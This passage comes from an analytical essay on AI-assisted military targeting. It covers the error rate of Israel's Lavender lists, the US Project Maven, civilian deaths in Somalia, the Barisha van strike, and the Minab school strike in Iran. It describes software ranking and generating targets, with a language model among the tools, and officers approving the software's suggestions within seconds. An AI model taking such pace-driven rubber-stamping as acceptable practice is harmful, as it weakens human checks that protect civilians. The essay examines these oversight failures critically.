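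The 90 per cent figure is also uncertain. If the sample contained 300 names, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 87 to 93 per cent, leaving roughly 2,400 to 5,000 entries wrong. The checkers also had to rely on the army's own intelligence and definition of a militant, and mistakes in either would not show up in the result. According to Screen Daily's interview with the directors, the film mentions a 15 per cent error rate that the army considered acceptable. At that rate, 5,550 entries would be wrong.

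These are wrong entries on the list, not wrongful deaths, because the army did not necessarily attack everyone listed and sometimes bombed a house when the target was elsewhere. The list's accuracy also concerns only the people on it, not others in the building. Even a perfectly accurate list would have led to the deaths of many children if the army bombed correctly identified men at home with their families. Abraham likewise says the film is mainly about killings that the army expected and accepted, rather than about mistakes.

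In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) discuss an analysis of Lavender that found violations of international humanitarian law. Their title is apt because if an army knows a list's error rate and approves the list after a check that can hardly lower that rate, it can roughly predict how many entries will be wrong, but not which ones.

### Fewer names instead of longer watching

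No army could have watched 37,000 people for eight hours each during the first weeks of the war, so the practical alternative to a quick review was probably a shorter list. RUSI's analysis concluded that Israel's use of AI in Gaza was more about speed than accuracy, and Screen Daily's interview with the directors describes officers under pressure to produce a "quantity of targets".

Without the software, Israel might have dropped as many bombs on less specific targets, such as whole neighbourhoods. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI generated targets at unprecedented speed and made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. If the second claim is right, the names partly served to justify destruction that leaders already wanted, and a slower review might have removed the justification without stopping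 the bombing. Ben Daniel is a critic writing in the magazine that broke the Lavender story, and nobody can observe the war that Israel would have fought without the software. But the order of 7 October came about two weeks before the sweeping approval of Lavender's lists, so the army had loosened its rules before it depended on the software for names.

A minimum review time for each file would at least have limited how many people officers could approve by name. With 100 analysts each spending a full working day on a file, the army could have approved at most 1,400 people in the first two weeks after it adopted the lists. The other 35,600 people on the lists would have had to wait. If Lavender was as accurate as the army believed, most of them were militants, and some would have kept fighting Israeli soldiers in the meantime.

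## American AI-supported targeting from Somalia to Iran

The United States has used AI to help find targets since 2017, mainly through a programme called Project Maven. One part of the programme is computer vision software that detects objects such as people and vehicles in drone video and other images, which affects what people notice while they are watching. The other part is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, which puts many kinds of intelligence on one map and helps staff approve targets quickly, so they can make more decisions in an hour.

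### Project Maven's two parts

The Pentagon started Maven because it was recording more drone video than its analysts could watch. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about the programme, describes five people who stared at drone video all day and still missed a lot. Maven's first product picked out objects in video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones. The military deployed it in December 2017, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

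According to a review of Manson's book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), special operations forces in Somalia found the early software useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found that it could sometimes spot people and vehicles. During one raid, it detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

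People must notice someone before they can recognize or identify him. Software that marked a child at the edge of the picture might make a crew wait. But analysts who look only at what the software has marked may miss whatever it misses, and may learn less about the people around a target. The Australian experiment on video labels cannot show whether such marking helps or hurts overall, because its cadets saw one person at a time and had nothing to search for.

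The Maven Smart System began as an idea of Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the programme until 2021. Manson says Cukor wanted a digital map with white dots that staff could click to get the coordinates for a strike. Palantir built the system after Google, whose employees had protested, decided not to renew its contract. The system takes in about 179 data feeds, according to the latest public figure Manson knew of.

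*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a speech of 12 March 2026 by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Stanley said the system replaced eight or nine others, and that commanders could now identify a target, choose how to attack it and start the attack, all in one place. From late 2024 it used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which the Pentagon has since barred. Commanders could ask for a list of radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, ranked by importance. After an attack, the system could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

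### How fast the system works

In 2025 Vice Admiral Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets on the battlefield". He also claimed that a 20-person team at Fort Bragg had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports both claims.

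If those 20 people made all 1,000 decisions, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Whitworth did not combine the two figures, and some decisions are easy, so this is only a rough estimate of the pace. Kraus quotes an officer from Manson's book who used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession.

The figures from actual wars are lower. In 2022 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to find possible targets for Ukraine. Kraus reports that it passed along 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day. In Iran, American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Central Command figures cited by Vision of Humanity. That is about 42 an hour, but the rate does not show how long anyone spent reviewing each target, since staff may have approved many of the fixed ones long before the war.

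Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, wrote on 11 March 2026 that AI could shorten processes from hours or even days to seconds. In the same post, which the Georgetown University research centre CSET quoted, he said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, but he did not say how long they took to decide.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

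In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published an analysis of whether American strikes in Somalia became more or less harmful after Maven arrived. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, gives December 2017 as the date when the software reached Baledogle, an airbase used by American special forces. The analysis compares the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures:

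| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The higher rate accounts for the other 19. With so few strikes, the change from 1 in 7 to just over 1 in 5 could also be chance.

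The comparison cannot isolate the software's effect, because several other things changed at about the same time. In 2017, shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military began to use private contractors more. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes or more deaths per strike.

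Treating December 2017 as the start of AI-supported strikes is also a problem because special operations forces in Somalia disconnected the early software. For part of the second period, it may not have influenced any decisions. Kraus does not say how long it stayed disconnected.

The death counts are uncertain too. Airwars compiles them from official statements, local and international news, social media and military documents (The Intercept, 2020). The 104 deaths in the table already exceed the low estimate of 91 that Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives for the whole campaign since 2007. That estimate includes only reports that Airwars rated as fair or that American forces had confirmed, so the new analysis probably includes some weaker reports. The American military has confirmed only five civilian deaths.

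Shabibi rightly concludes that there is no evidence the software reduced harm, but the figures are equally weak evidence that it increased harm. If Maven made some strikes safer, the looser rules could have hidden the improvement. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war.

A better study would compare strikes made with and without the software, in the same country and under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and it may not always know. After American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped to identify targets. The military later acknowledged killing Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in those strikes. When Airwars asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no sign that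 anyone had used it, then that the command had "no way of knowing" whether the officer had been referring to the strike that killed him.

Researchers will find it even harder to study the current software in Somalia. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that American forces carried out at least 104 strikes there in the first eleven months of 2026, but that the regional command stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025.

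### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was directed at the compound. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack on it.

The vehicle was a van carrying three men. The survivor, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, says his friends were driving him home from their work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and Barakat lost his right hand.

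NPR obtained the military's confidential report on the attack and described it in *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023). At 11.26 p.m. troops saw the van approach a junction where American forces had just been fighting. It turned towards the compound, with soldiers about 344 metres ahead, and drove another 165 metres. At 11.27 an aircraft fired warning shots about 15 metres in front of it. NPR calculated that even at 15 miles an hour the driver would have had only two or three seconds to react before the van reached the spot where the shots landed. American forces then hit the van and fired again at the men as they fled.

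The military said the men were enemy combatants who had ignored warnings. Its reviewers found that they had shown "hostile intent", and Central Command called the reports of civilian casualties not credible. But NPR found little evidence for the military's account beyond the troops' quick assessment that night. A pilot had taken a second explosion as a sign of weapons in the van, but the report later could not establish what the explosion was. An official withdrew an early claim that someone had fired from the van.

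The reviewers also doubted photographs of the damage because the files lacked time and location data. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm* points out that most social media companies automatically remove such data. In 2024 Central Command told NPR that it had nearly finished a second review of whether the men were civilians. Shabibi reports that the military never released the results.

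If this account of Maven's part is right, the software correctly detected a van and brought the three men inside to the troops' attention, but it gave no one more time to find out who they were. People had about a minute, in the dark and close to a gunfight, to decide what the men intended. If nobody had noticed the van, the men might have passed safely or run into the soldiers on the road.

One member of the Maven team claimed that earlier use of the software would have saved the ten civilians killed in the 2021 Kabul strike. The software might have detected a child whom people missed, but somebody would still have needed the time and authority to stop the strike.

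### Buildings and people as targets in Iran

The American campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. The White House says American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Klare reports that these included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. A Foreign Policy In Focus commentary critical of Maven gives a total of 13,500 strikes and says the programme supported almost all of them.

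These three categories make up a little under 40 per cent of the total, and they mostly describe places and equipment. A strike on a radar station may kill its operators, but even before AI, planners working from maps and satellite pictures would not normally have known much about the operators. Choosing such targets faster therefore does little to reduce planners' recognition of the people they may kill.

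A hurried review can leave out a check on what a building is used for and who is inside. Someone who watches a warehouse for a day and sees families carrying in bedding learns that it is a shelter, and may also begin to think about those families. Knowing that it is a shelter should be enough to stop the strike, whether or not the observer feels anything about them.

Some of the targets in Iran were people. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the first day's strikes killed the country's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Maven could also put senior commanders on the same kind of ranked list as radar stations. When the target is a man whom analysts or drone crews would once have followed for weeks, a faster process could remove their recognition of him as a person as well as checks on his identity. The published totals do not show how many strikes targeted people,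 or how long anyone watched them beforehand.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, American forces hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, with Tomahawk cruise missiles. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports at least 168 deaths, more than 100 of them children under 12. A UN mission later counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

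The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. Satellite images show that a wall separated the two by 2016. According to a preliminary Central Command assessment described by Klare, American intelligence maps did not show that the building had become a school. In March officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed "human error in wartime".

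Later reporting attributed a larger role in the school strike to AI. In September 2026 Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who said that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays these findings, but its headline overstates them by mentioning only AI. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

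The Pentagon has published no final finding. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported that investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike, but that the results had not been released. It is still unclear what information Maven used to recommend the site, whether a person had already listed it as part of the base, and how long anyone spent reviewing it.

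Old information could have caused this mistake with or without AI. An analyst using an outdated map would have identified the building as a military site, and so would software using the same map. A reviewer who checked the software's recommendation against that map would not have found the error. Only a more recent source, such as a new satellite picture or an agent in the town, could have revealed it. Lawfare argues that the real problem was a deeply flawed process for choosing targets, whether or not it included AI. That is probably right, but overreliance on software may have been one of the flaws, especially if it replaced hours that an analyst might have spent looking for newer pictures.

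Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. David Deptula, also a retired general, told the military news site Task & Purpose that the critical distinction was between AI supporting the process and AI controlling it. But the person who makes the final decision may have no way of knowing that the building is a school. At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses said that human approval might not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

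### How the military used the saved time

Supporters of Maven argue that software can free people to examine difficult targets more closely. General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his command often left information unused because it had too few analysts. Lauren Spink of CIVIC also says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that AI could help armed forces reduce civilian casualties, provided humans remain accountable.

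The argument is sound in principle. If software can match a radar signal to a known air defence site in seconds, an analyst has more time to check whether the building next door is a clinic. Software can also search recordings that nobody would otherwise have watched, which would be an improvement even if analysts spent no longer on each target.

There is little public evidence that the military has used the time in this way. Whitworth's comparison of 20 people with 2,000 suggests that it used much of the saving to reduce staff. If all 2,000 had stayed and chosen the same number of targets, they could have spent about 100 times as many hours on each target as the team of 20 could. In Iran, the military apparently used some of the saving to carry out more strikes. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that the military was using these systems mainly to generate as many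 potential high-value targets as possible. He thought that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

The reported staff cuts before Minab point to the same conclusion. According to Erfan, they included deep cuts to the office responsible for protecting civilians, where any analysts that Maven had freed might have been useful.

Staff could still have spent longer reviewing some difficult targets. A command could approve 900 radar sites and missile launchers quickly and spend days on a single house, and its published totals would look much the same as if it had reviewed every target quickly. To show that it had spent longer on difficult targets, it would need to publish how long staff spent on different kinds of target before and after Maven, and how many they rejected. Nearly all the figures officials have publicised are about speed and the number of targets struck.
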